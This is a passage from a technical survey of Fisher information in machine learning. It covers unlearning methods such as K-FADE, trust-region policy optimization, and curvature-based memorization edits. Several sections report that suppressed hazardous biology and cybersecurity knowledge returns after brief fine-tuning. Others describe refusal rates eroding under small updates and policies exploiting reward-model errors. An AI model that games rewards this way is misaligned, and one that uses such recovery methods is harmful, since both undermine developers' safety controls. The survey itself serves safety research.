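The Fisher describes the effects of small weight changes, but shrinking a weight to 2% of its value is a large change. Foster and colleagues also use the empirical Fisher, which nearly vanishes on well-learned examples, so a weight that stores a perfectly memorized phone number may have a tiny Fisher value on the forget set.

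*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho et al., 2024) uses the ratio of the two empirical Fishers to decide where unlearning starts. The method trains with LoRA, but first it moves part of each original matrix into the low-rank addition, choosing the part that best approximates the rows with high ratios. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Training then suppresses the forget set until the model reproduces it less well than text it has never seen. The table shows the effect on three GPT-Neo models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

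| Model size | Passes through the data, random start | Passes, Fisher start | Perplexity before unlearning | Perplexity after, random start | Perplexity after, Fisher start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 11.4 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 20.0 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 14.7 |
| 2.7 billion | 17.8 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

The Fisher start sped up unlearning on all three models, but it did not always reduce the damage to the model. When Cha and colleagues replaced their bounded loss with ordinary gradient ascent on the forget set, the Fisher start raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 31.8 to 54.5. Concentrating updates on weights that matter to the forget set seems to amplify both the helpful and harmful effects of the loss.

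In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) use relative importance to scale the subtraction of weight changes. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set alone, then subtract the resulting weight changes from the model that learned everything. To spare retained knowledge, they multiply each change by g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²), where g_f and g_r are the weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets. They call these squares a Fisher approximation, but they square each dataset's average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients of its examples. If a weight's gradients on two retained examples are +10 and −10, the average is zero and the method subtracts the full change, although the mean squared gradient is 100. The scaling still worked better than plain subtraction, and so did a version that uses absolute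 gradients. The benefit may therefore come from comparing the two sets rather than from anything specific to Fisher information.

### Penalizing changes

An EWC penalty can also protect retained behaviour during unlearning. The developer trains the model to do worse on the forget set and adds the penalty, with Fisher entries computed on the retain set.

Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025), in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, consider a harder case, in which a speaker asks for some recordings to be deleted and the developer no longer has the rest of the training data. They compute the Fisher information using only the recordings to be deleted. In place of the missing data, they make slightly altered copies of these recordings, each aimed at a different emotion, and train the model to predict that emotion.

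Fisher information computed on the forgotten recordings identifies the weights that affect predictions on those recordings. An ordinary EWC penalty with these entries would protect the predictions that the developer wants to change, along with any general speech-processing skill that the recordings share with the rest of the data. Ren and colleagues say that more important weights receive stronger constraints, but they also say that they convert the entries with an inverse square root, which would do the opposite, leaving the weights behind the forgotten predictions free to change and holding the others in place. In either version, a weight that matters only to data left out of the Fisher calculation has an entry of zero, the same as a weight that does nothing.

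Recall on new speakers was higher with the penalty than without it. The original model's average recall was 90%. After it unlearned 100 recordings by gradient ascent, its recall was 20% without protection, 36% with the altered recordings and 51% with both the altered recordings and the penalty. With random labels instead of gradient ascent, the figures were 48%, 68% and 70%. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the versions with the penalty also used much smaller alterations. Testing a penalty with equal strength on every weight would show whether the Fisher entries contributed anything.

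Suppression can also produce a very different model from retraining. A model trained without the 100 recordings still had 96% recall on them, while the two unlearned models with the penalty had 11% and 14%, no better than guessing.

### K-FADE: the objective and the step

If the forget-set objective is nearly linear, each weight under an EWC penalty moves by g/(λF), at which point the penalty balances the gradient. Here g is the weight's gradient on the forget-set objective, F is its retain-set Fisher entry, and λ is the penalty strength. The result is a gradient step multiplied by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher. McKinney and colleagues' K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) computes this kind of step directly, using K-FAC or EK-FAC instead of the diagonal.

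The method starts from an objective to maximize:

L_F(θ) − γ E_{x ~ retain set} KL( p(· | x, θ₀) ‖ p(· | x, θ) ).

L_F rises as outputs in the forget set become less likely, θ₀ are the original weights, and γ sets the price of changing retained behaviour. First-order methods estimate that price from a small batch at each step. K-FADE replaces the KL term with ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set, equal to the Fisher for softmax outputs. This allows each step to take account of thousands of retained passages. The method also approximates L_F by its gradient g. The best direction is then the natural gradient, and the full update is

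δ = α (G + λI)⁻¹g / √( gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g ),

where λ is the damping and α is the step size.

The denominator ensures that δᵀ(G + λI)δ = α², so the predicted KL divergence on the retain set is at most α²/2, however large the gradient is. McKinney and colleagues found that this kept a fixed α stable over several steps and made α and λ easier to choose separately. However, the limit applies to each step separately. When taking several steps, they divide the forget set into equal parts and refit G before each step, so G measures distance from the current model rather than the original.

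They fit G only on the retain set. Including the forget set would penalize the changes unlearning is supposed to make, and in their tests it led to more side effects.

The choice of L_F depends on the goal. For approximate retraining, K-FADE uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The step then has essentially the same direction as the one the influence formula gives for removing the forget set. The influence formula also fixes the step's length, whereas K-FADE's user chooses it by trying several values of α.

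The suppression loss is −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the token in the forget set. The cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes when the model has confidently memorized a token, but the gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit has magnitude 1 for every p.

### K-FADE on hazardous knowledge

McKinney and colleagues tested suppression on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They took four update steps on biology papers and then four on cybersecurity documents, changing only weights in layers 3 to 6 of Zephyr-7B. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, with harmless cybersecurity documents added for the last four steps.

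The table compares K-FADE with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on forget-set text, and ELM, which trains the model to continue such text harmlessly. WMDP and MMLU scores are accuracy in percent, and MT-Bench scores are quality ratings out of 10 from GPT-4. The last row is the mean KL divergence per token from the original model on answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

| Measure | Original | ELM | RMU | K-FADE |
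|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.3 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.7 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| MMLU | 58.4 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.2 | 6.86 | 6.71 | 6.91 |
| KL on Alpaca, nats | 0 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. K-FADE had smaller side effects. Its KL divergence was little more than half of RMU's, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Alpaca was not used to fit G, so the protection extended beyond the retain set.

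Unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, which a school textbook would explain, the unlearned model produced a string of meaningless fragments. The divergence on that answer was 17.8 nats per token. Just 50 such answers among the 30,000 would account for the entire average divergence of 0.029.

McKinney and colleagues attribute the failure to the forget set, which consists of virology papers. The retain set probably contributed too. General Wikipedia text contains relatively little cell biology, so G only weakly penalizes changes that affect the model's knowledge of it. The damping was only 10⁻¹⁴, so nothing else limited large updates in directions that the retain set does not constrain. Adding harmless biology to the retain set would be a natural remedy, but it might also protect some of the hazardous knowledge.

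### K-FADE as a substitute for retraining

The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (ToFU) lets researchers compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. They fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares how much probability the unlearned and retrained models assign to correct answers about the removed authors, relative to similar wrong ones. A high value means the test found no clear difference. Model utility combines performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

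A single K-FADE step on Llama-2-7B reached a forget quality of 0.87 when removing 5% of the authors, compared with 0.63 for SimNPO, a strong first-order method. The table gives the results for removing 10%. Its last column shows the word overlap between the model's answers about the remaining authors and the correct answers.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on remaining authors |
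|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

K-FADE was much better than SimNPO on forget quality, but in some respects it was not close to retraining. The model lost nearly half of its overlap on authors it was supposed to remember, a loss that is largely hidden in the combined utility score. When asked about a removed author's genre, the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer, while K-FADE's model repeated variations of the author's name. The table also shows each method at the settings that maximized the product of forget quality and utility. A developer who needs unlearning could not choose settings this way, because calculating forget quality requires a retrained model, which they would not have.

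On a smaller model, Phi-1.5, K-FAC and EK-FAC achieved a given forget quality with far less change on the retain set than a diagonal approximation did. Golatkar and colleagues had also found the diagonal too inaccurate for a Newton step. Fitting EK-FAC on the full retain set took about as long as retraining on ToFU's small dataset, but K-FAC, or EK-FAC fitted on fewer examples, was faster.

### Further training and stored updates

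K-FADE is not robust, because a short period of further training on documents related to the forget set restored nearly all of the model's accuracy on WMDP biology. It withstood training on general Wikipedia text better than RMU and ELM did. That training returned accuracy to its original level in models treated with those two methods. General text is unlikely to have taught those models so much specialized biology in a short time, so most of the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

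A developer who controls the model can respond by storing the unlearning update (the difference between the unlearned and original weights) and adding it again after any later training. This reduced accuracy on WMDP biology even in models that had trained on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with those of RMU or ELM. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data but keeps the weights. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes the model can leave the update out. The stored update depends on the Fisher at the old weights, so its side effects may differ after further training.

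McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that K-FADE is not an effective defence for a model with public weights. They offer no formal guarantee about how much knowledge it removes, and they note that the edited model is much less fluent on topics in the forget set.

### Whether missing outputs mean missing knowledge

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge is gone when a model stops producing it, using six first-order unlearning methods, none of them Fisher-based. They applied each method, briefly trained the model again and measured how much performance returned. The table shows token accuracy in percent for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model. Each cell gives the accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

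| Unlearning | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| One request, small updates | 78.9 / 65.4 / 76.6 | 65.5 / 54.0 / 65.2 |
| 100 requests, small updates | 78.9 / 9.1 / 80.0 | 65.5 / 6.2 / 65.0 |
| 100 requests, large updates | 78.9 / 0.0 / 2.1 | 65.5 / 0.0 / 1.8 |

After 100 requests, accuracy on the forget set was below 10% with both small and large updates. The model with small updates recovered completely, while the one with large updates hardly recovered, so low accuracy alone does not show that the knowledge is gone. The model with large updates could no longer predict any text well, so its lasting loss of accuracy was not successful unlearning either. No method tested on Yi-6B permanently reduced accuracy on the forget set while preserving performance on the retain set.

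Training on the forget set could teach the material afresh, which would look like recovery and may explain why forget-set accuracy sometimes ended above its original level. It doesn't explain as easily why retain-set accuracy also returned. Xu and colleagues also report that training on unrelated text restored the models' internal activations about as well as training on the forget set did.

One study used Fisher information to look for a difference that accuracy doesn't show. For each layer, it plotted the distribution of the diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Damaging updates shifted the distribution towards zero. Relearning moved it back if the model could recover, but otherwise the shift remained.

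This makes the Fisher a useful sign of general damage but a poor test for specific knowledge. The distribution of its entries does not show which weights they belong to, so it can return to its original shape without the original knowledge returning. The clearest difference also appears only after relearning, when accuracy already shows whether the knowledge was removed. The entries also depend on the model's confidence, so they can change without the model losing information.

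A more direct test requires knowing which weights hold the knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. For each group of people, this training could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. *LACUNA* then applied three unlearning methods and checked whether they changed the right weights. The score is the probability that a weight holding the information shows more sign of unlearning than one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

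In the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights in advance. But SimNPO's location score was only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method, and the other two methods scored lower than SimNPO. After further training on other people's details, the informed method leaked the fewest addresses.

Changing the right weights was not always necessary, because SimNPO resisted recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Ordinary training may also spread knowledge across many more weights than this experiment allowed.

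Weight selection assumes that the knowledge is stored in the weights with a high ratio of forget-set to retain-set Fisher information. Boglioni and colleagues did not test any Fisher-based method, but researchers could use their models to check this assumption directly.

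## Natural gradients and trust regions in policy optimization

K-FADE's update is a natural gradient step whose length is set by a limit on KL divergence. Reinforcement learning researchers developed an update of the same form about a decade earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own behaviour rather than from examples of correct answers. A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action a in state x. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A reward scores the result, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

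The advantage A(x, a) is how much more reward the policy can expect after taking action a in state x than it gets on average from that state. The policy gradient is

g = E[ A(x, a) ∇ log π(a | x) ],

which is the average score weighted by advantage. A step along g makes better-than-average actions more likely. The policy also generates its own training data, so a step that is too long can do lasting damage, because a bad policy collects bad data for the next update.

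### Kakade's natural policy gradient

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, replaced the policy gradient g with F⁻¹g, the direction that gains the most reward per unit of KL divergence. F is the Fisher information matrix of the policy's action probabilities in each state, averaged over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

Kakade proved that F⁻¹g is also the weight vector w for which wᵀs, where s is the score, best predicts the value of each action in the least-squares sense. A small step of size α along w multiplies each action's probability by about 1 + αwᵀs, so the probabilities of the actions with the highest predicted value grow by the largest factor.

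A two-state problem shows the practical difference. The policy gets a reward of 1 per step for staying in the first state and 2 for staying in the second. The plain gradient weights learning in each state by how often the policy visits it, so a policy that started mostly in the first state learned to stay there. Its share of time in the second state fell from 20% to about one in ten million before it recovered. Dividing by F cancels this weighting, and the natural gradient found the best policy about ten million times sooner. Kakade calculated the gradients exactly, but with sampled data, neither method could learn much about a state that the policy almost never visits.

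In another test, Kakade rescaled the policy's parameters and found that the natural gradient's learning curves changed slightly. He attributes this to the averaging over states, but the visit frequencies depend only on the policy, not on its parameterization. Damping is a likelier cause because it breaks invariance. Kakade added about 0.001 times the identity to F in every simulation because the policies were becoming deterministic and F was becoming singular.

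### Trust region policy optimization

The natural gradient gives a direction but leaves the step size to the user. If the step is αF⁻¹g with a fixed α, the predicted KL divergence is ½α²gᵀF⁻¹g, so a gradient ten times larger causes 100 times the divergence. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, fixed the divergence instead. Their method, TRPO, maximizes a surrogate for the reward,

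L(θ) = E[ (π_θ(a | x) / π_old(a | x)) A(x, a) ],

subject to a limit ε on the mean KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. The states, actions and advantages all come from the old policy, and the probability ratio corrects for the change in how often the new policy would choose each action. Each update has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantages of its actions.
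2. Compute g, the gradient of L at the current weights.
3. Solve Fv = g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors, never F itself.
4. Scale v so that the predicted divergence equals the limit, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out.
5. Measure L and the KL divergence on the sampled data, and shorten the step until L has improved and the divergence is within the limit. If no step passes, keep the old policy.
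6. Discard the data and collect more.

The fifth step, a line search, is necessary because the third and fourth rely on a linear approximation to L and a quadratic one to the divergence. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the calculated step may therefore exceed the divergence limit or fail to improve L. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the method still takes a lot of computation even though it avoids the full matrix, because every conjugate gradient iteration needs a Fisher-vector product and every line search needs more evaluations of the policy.

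Schulman and colleagues used the true Fisher information matrix, summing over all possible actions in each visited state. The policy learned at a similar rate when they used only the recorded actions, as one would expect when those actions come from the policy itself.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested TRPO on four simulated robot control problems, limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies to 0.01 nats per update. Kakade's natural gradient method, using the best fixed step size found in a search, did well on the two easier problems but never learned to make the hopping or walking robot move forward. TRPO solved all four. Both methods update the policy in the same direction, so the improvement came from how TRPO controls the length of each update.

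### What happens to the guarantee

The theory behind TRPO gives a lower bound on the new policy's total reward J:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + L/(1 − γ) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)².

M is the largest possible advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Maximizing the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse.

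The bound is too loose to justify the updates that TRPO makes. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 nats lowers the bound by 396, while L/(1 − γ) cannot exceed 100. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if the largest divergence is below about 0.00001 nats. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps chosen with this penalty would be very small, so they replaced it with a limit on the divergence.

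Schulman and colleagues also replaced the largest divergence with the mean, since no one can check every state. This matters for safety because the mean can stay small even when the policy changes greatly in rare states. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request, and an update lowers the chance of refusing these from 99% to 0.6% without changing anything else. The divergence on harmful requests is about 5 nats, but the mean is only 0.005, half of TRPO's limit. They compared the two limits and found similar results, but only on cart-pole balancing, the one problem where they could calculate the maximum.

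Sampling weakens the guarantee further. The bound assumes exact advantages, while TRPO estimates them from a batch. The line search corrects for linearization error on that batch, but it uses the same noisy advantages. It also cannot detect changes in the policy at states outside the batch.

### What PPO and GRPO keep

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps TRPO's surrogate but drops the Fisher matrix and the KL limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it as a simpler method that needs only ordinary gradients. Let r be the probability ratio between the new and old policies for a sampled action. PPO maximizes the average of

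min( rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ),

where clip holds r between the two limits, and c is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% earns nothing further.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio past the limit, but the ratio can still pass it. Once a sample's ratio has passed the limit in the rewarded direction, its gradient is zero, so that sample cannot pull the policy back. Gradients from other samples change the same weights and can push the ratio further out.

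The same ratio can also correspond to very different divergences. Raising an action's probability from 0.1% to 0.12% and scaling the others down to match produces a divergence of 0.00002 nats. Raising it from 80% to 96% produces a divergence of 0.18 nats, about 10,000 times as much, although r is 1.2 in both cases.

Clipping nevertheless works well in practice. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping with c = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty that adapted to a target divergence averaged 0.74, the best with a fixed penalty averaged 0.72, and the surrogate without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) cites earlier research that found PPO often raises its surrogate while lowering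 the true reward, and that attributes PPO's success partly to other stabilizing techniques.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) adapts PPO to language models. PPO trains a second network to estimate advantages. GRPO instead samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

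GRPO clips the ratio for each token, which does little to limit the change in a whole response. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 500 tokens makes the response 145 times more likely. GRPO also usually includes a KL penalty, but this measures distance from a fixed reference model, not from the previous policy.

### Restoring the geometry or the limit

*ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) restores the Fisher metric, which PPO dropped, without using a separate old policy. In its simplest version, it divides the gradient of each response's log-probability by an estimate of the gradient's Fisher length, layer by layer, and then multiplies the result by the advantage. This limits how much KL divergence each response can contribute, but it does not limit the whole update, because contributions in the same direction reinforce one another.

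A second version also accounts for overlap between responses. If the rows of J are the log-probability gradients of the sampled responses and A is the list of their advantages, the update for a layer is

Jᵀ(JJᵀ + cI)⁻¹A = (JᵀJ + cI)⁻¹JᵀA,

where c is now the damping. JᵀJ is proportional to a Fisher estimate from the sampled responses, and JᵀA is proportional to the policy gradient, so this is a damped natural gradient. The left-hand form inverts a matrix with only one row per response.

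Abrahamsen tested ISOPO on school mathematics problems with a 600-million-parameter model. After 50 steps, dividing by the Fisher length and dividing by the Euclidean length both improved accuracy, but only the Fisher version reduced the divergence from the initial model. This suggests the metric itself matters, though the test used one small model and a few runs of each method.

*QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026) restores the limit instead. For each prompt, the target policy is the one with the highest expected reward within a KL divergence ε of the old policy. It multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(R/λ), up to a constant, where R is the response's reward and λ depends on ε and on the rewards for that prompt. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, a limit of 0.01 nats allows one update to raise this share to about 57%. If a response's probability rises above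 its value under the target policy, QUATRO's loss lowers it again, whereas PPO's clipped objective does not.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio per response. The columns give the percentage of problems the model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

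| Method | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.7 | 64.4 |
| GSPO | 32.2 | 60.9 |
| QUATRO, limit 0.1 | 32.6 | 63.7 |
| QUATRO, limit 0.01 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| QUATRO, limit 0.001 | 29.7 | 68.7 |

A tighter limit kept the responses more varied, which helped when the model had many attempts but lowered accuracy on a single attempt. This may be partly because the model learned less in the same number of updates. The evidence for stability is stronger. GSPO became unstable when Lee and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold or reused each batch for several updates, while QUATRO did not. The limit is still approximate in practice, because the method estimates λ from eight responses and takes only a few gradient steps towards the solution.

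Other evidence suggests that a more faithful KL limit does not always improve performance. In *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clip each token according to r − 1 − log r, a common single-sample estimate of KL divergence. With their threshold of 0.07, this is equivalent to clipping r to between 0.671 and 1.422, so it is another form of ratio clipping and has the same weaknesses.

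On three mathematics competitions, Wu and colleagues' method averaged 23.4% accuracy with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary clipping averaged 19.8% at its usual setting and 22.6% after tuning. The 0.8-point gain over tuned clipping is smaller than the standard deviation of about 1 point across their method's three runs. Clipping based on the full KL divergence reached only 19.1%, but they used the threshold that worked best for their own estimate, and the full-divergence version may need a different one.

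### Why small updates can add up to a large change

TRPO, PPO and QUATRO all measure change from a recent policy, which moves with each update, so limiting each update does not limit the total change. While the quadratic approximation holds, ten equal updates in the same direction produce 100 times the KL divergence of one, as with repeated fine-tuning. Ten such updates of 0.01 nats each therefore give a total of about 1 nat. If the updates were at right angles to each other in the Fisher metric, the total would be 0.1 nats.

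If a policy has a 99% chance of refusing a harmful request, and ten successive updates each lower that chance as far as a divergence limit of 0.01 nats allows, the chance falls to 97% after the first update and 46% after the tenth. The exact divergence from the original policy is then 0.72 nats, which is less than the quadratic estimate but still 72 times the limit on each update.

Developers control total drift with a separate penalty that compares the policy with a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

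E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Lian describes two ways to apply the penalty. PPO for language models often subtracts it from the reward for each token, while GRPO includes it in the objective. Some methods, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, leave it out, and Abrahamsen used no penalty in any of the ISOPO experiments. Without this penalty or some other check against the original model, a method has no direct control over how far the trained model drifts from the original.

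The penalty can still leave only a loose bound on divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective, its divergence from that model is at most 1/β, which is 100 nats per response when β = 0.01.

The two controls can be combined. Lee and colleagues prove that adding the penalty to QUATRO's objective gives a policy proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the trust-region solution and the reference model. When β = 1, the trust-region solution and the reference model have equal weight. The penalty pulls every update towards the reference model without setting a fixed limit on the distance from it.

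### Limiting a safety cost

KL divergence treats all changes in behaviour alike, so another approach is to limit harm directly. In constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, each state and action has a cost as well as a reward. The policy must maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost below a chosen limit. Let c now be the gradient of the expected cost, and let m be the margin left before the cost reaches its limit. Each update approximately solves

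maximize gᵀδ, subject to cᵀδ ≤ m and ½δᵀFδ ≤ ε.

In the earlier example, with F = diag(100, 1), g = (1, 1) and a KL budget of 0.005 nats, the best update without a safety cost is about (0.001, 0.0995). If the cost rises only with the second parameter, so that c = (0, 1), and the margin is 0.05, the best update becomes about (0.0087, 0.05). This update uses the rest of the KL budget to change the first parameter, and the expected improvement falls from 0.1005 to 0.0587.

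If the policy already breaks the limit, m is negative, and an update within the trust region may not be able to fix the violation. Under the linear approximation, one update can reduce the cost by at most √(2ε cᵀF⁻¹c). If that is not enough, the algorithm needs a recovery procedure that reduces the cost over several updates.

With several costs, small errors can also change the calculated update a lot if the costs' natural gradients point in nearly the same direction. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) addresses this by replacing the natural gradients of the reward and costs with directions that are orthogonal in the Fisher metric. In these coordinates the trust region is an ordinary ball, and the problem has only about as many dimensions as there are costs. LOCU also ignores any cost that cannot reach its limit within the trust region. If some costs exceed their limits, LOCU looks for an update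 that reduces all of them without pushing the others over their limits.

Lim and Yoo tested LOCU on three simulated agents that had to follow a circular path while staying within boundaries and speed limits. LOCU met every limit with all three agents, and with two of them it earned the highest reward of any method that met every limit. When they tightened the limits or added redundant ones, its reward fell by about 21%, but it still met them all. On a harder task with a two-legged robot and six constraints, a standard solver using the original gradients produced poor updates but flagged only 2 of about 24,900 as inaccurate. A solver can therefore report success even when its answer is too sensitive to errors to be useful.

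LOCU controls costs only in the linear approximation around the current policy, and Lim and Yoo offer no guarantee that training as a whole will converge. The true cost can exceed its limit after an update because of curvature or sampling error in the cost estimate. The limit applies to expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause severe harm in rare cases.

### Reward errors within a KL limit

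Small updates and a penalty for moving away from a reference model do not correct a wrong reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the KL divergence from the initial language model grew, the large reward model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large reward model's score at a given divergence, so it acted much like stopping training early.

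Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can fail completely depends on how often the reward makes very large errors. For example, if the reference model gives a certain response one time in a million, a policy can give it one time in 640 while staying within 0.01 nats of the reference. If the reward mistakenly gives that response 10,000 points, the average reward rises by about 16 with no real improvement.

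When a policy makes a rare response much more common, its KL divergence from the reference model increases roughly in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the response's probability under the reference model. If reward errors grow faster than log(1/p) as responses become rarer, a policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues call such errors heavy-tailed and prove that some policies can then score arbitrarily well while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, loosening the KL penalty improves the policy. The reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, so the theorem describes a possible failure rather than one they observed.

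By the same arithmetic, a policy can have a small KL divergence from a safe model and still be unsafe. If the response that became 1,600 times more common is dangerous, the new policy is much less safe than its reference. The direction of the divergence also matters for rare behaviour, though it makes little difference for small changes to common behaviour. TRPO measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, and in that direction a limit of 0.01 nats would allow the dangerous response to appear about one time in 100.

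KL divergence can still be a useful predictor of side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could already do, even when both methods learned the new task equally well. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. They attribute the advantage to reinforcement learning starting from the model's own responses, which tends to lead it to solutions close to the original policy. But this is a pattern in average performance on other tasks and does not limit the worst change. If the new task is mathematics, the divergence is measured without any harmful requests, so two models with the same value could differ greatly in how often they refuse such requests.

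## Fisher information in interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its outputs, apply Fisher information to both weights and activations. For weights, they average over a large sample of text and rank directions in weight space by curvature, which shows which parts of a weight matrix the model uses across many inputs. For activations, they usually take one prompt at a time and measure how much a small change in the activations shifts the next-token distribution. Both calculations measure how sensitive the outputs are to changes along a direction, but they don't directly measure what the direction represents.

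### Splitting a weight matrix by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used K-FAC to look for the parts of a language model's weights that it needs to recite memorized text. K-FAC describes each layer with two small matrices, one for the activations entering it and one for the gradients at its output. Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of the activation matrix with eigenvalue μⱼ, and let uᵢ be an eigenvector of the gradient matrix with eigenvalue λᵢ. The layer's weight matrix is then a sum of simple components,

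W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and K-FAC gives the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ a curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The edit sorts the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the other coefficients to zero. Merullo and colleagues fitted K-FAC on about 20 million tokens and sampled the labels from the model, so they were approximating the true Fisher.

Removing the low-curvature components can target memorization even though earlier studies found that the loss curves sharply around memorized examples. Those studies measured one example at a time, while this method ranks components by their average curvature over many examples. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages out of a million, and each depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on all others. Averaged over the million passages, each direction's curvature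 is only 0.0001. A direction that helps with grammar everywhere, with a curvature of 1 on every passage, averages 1. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp individual directions largely cancel in the average. Fisher curvature is never negative, so they cannot strictly cancel, but averaging dilutes their curvature and puts them just as low in the ranking.

K-FAC can exaggerate this dilution because it can underestimate the curvature of weights that matter only on rare inputs, so EK-FAC might rank the components differently.

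Before editing the weights, the researchers checked whether memorized text relies more on the low-curvature directions than ordinary text does. They compared activations on both kinds of text in one layer of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Activations were 23% stronger on memorized text along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature, and 26% stronger on ordinary text along the tenth with the highest.

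### What the edit removes

The researchers edited two weight matrices in each of three of the model's layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns which weights to remove from examples of memorized text, and with a singular value decomposition (SVD) that drops the smallest components of a weight matrix without using any data. The table shows the percentage of passages that the model still completed word for word. None of the methods used the historical quotations for fitting or tuning.

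| Method | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |

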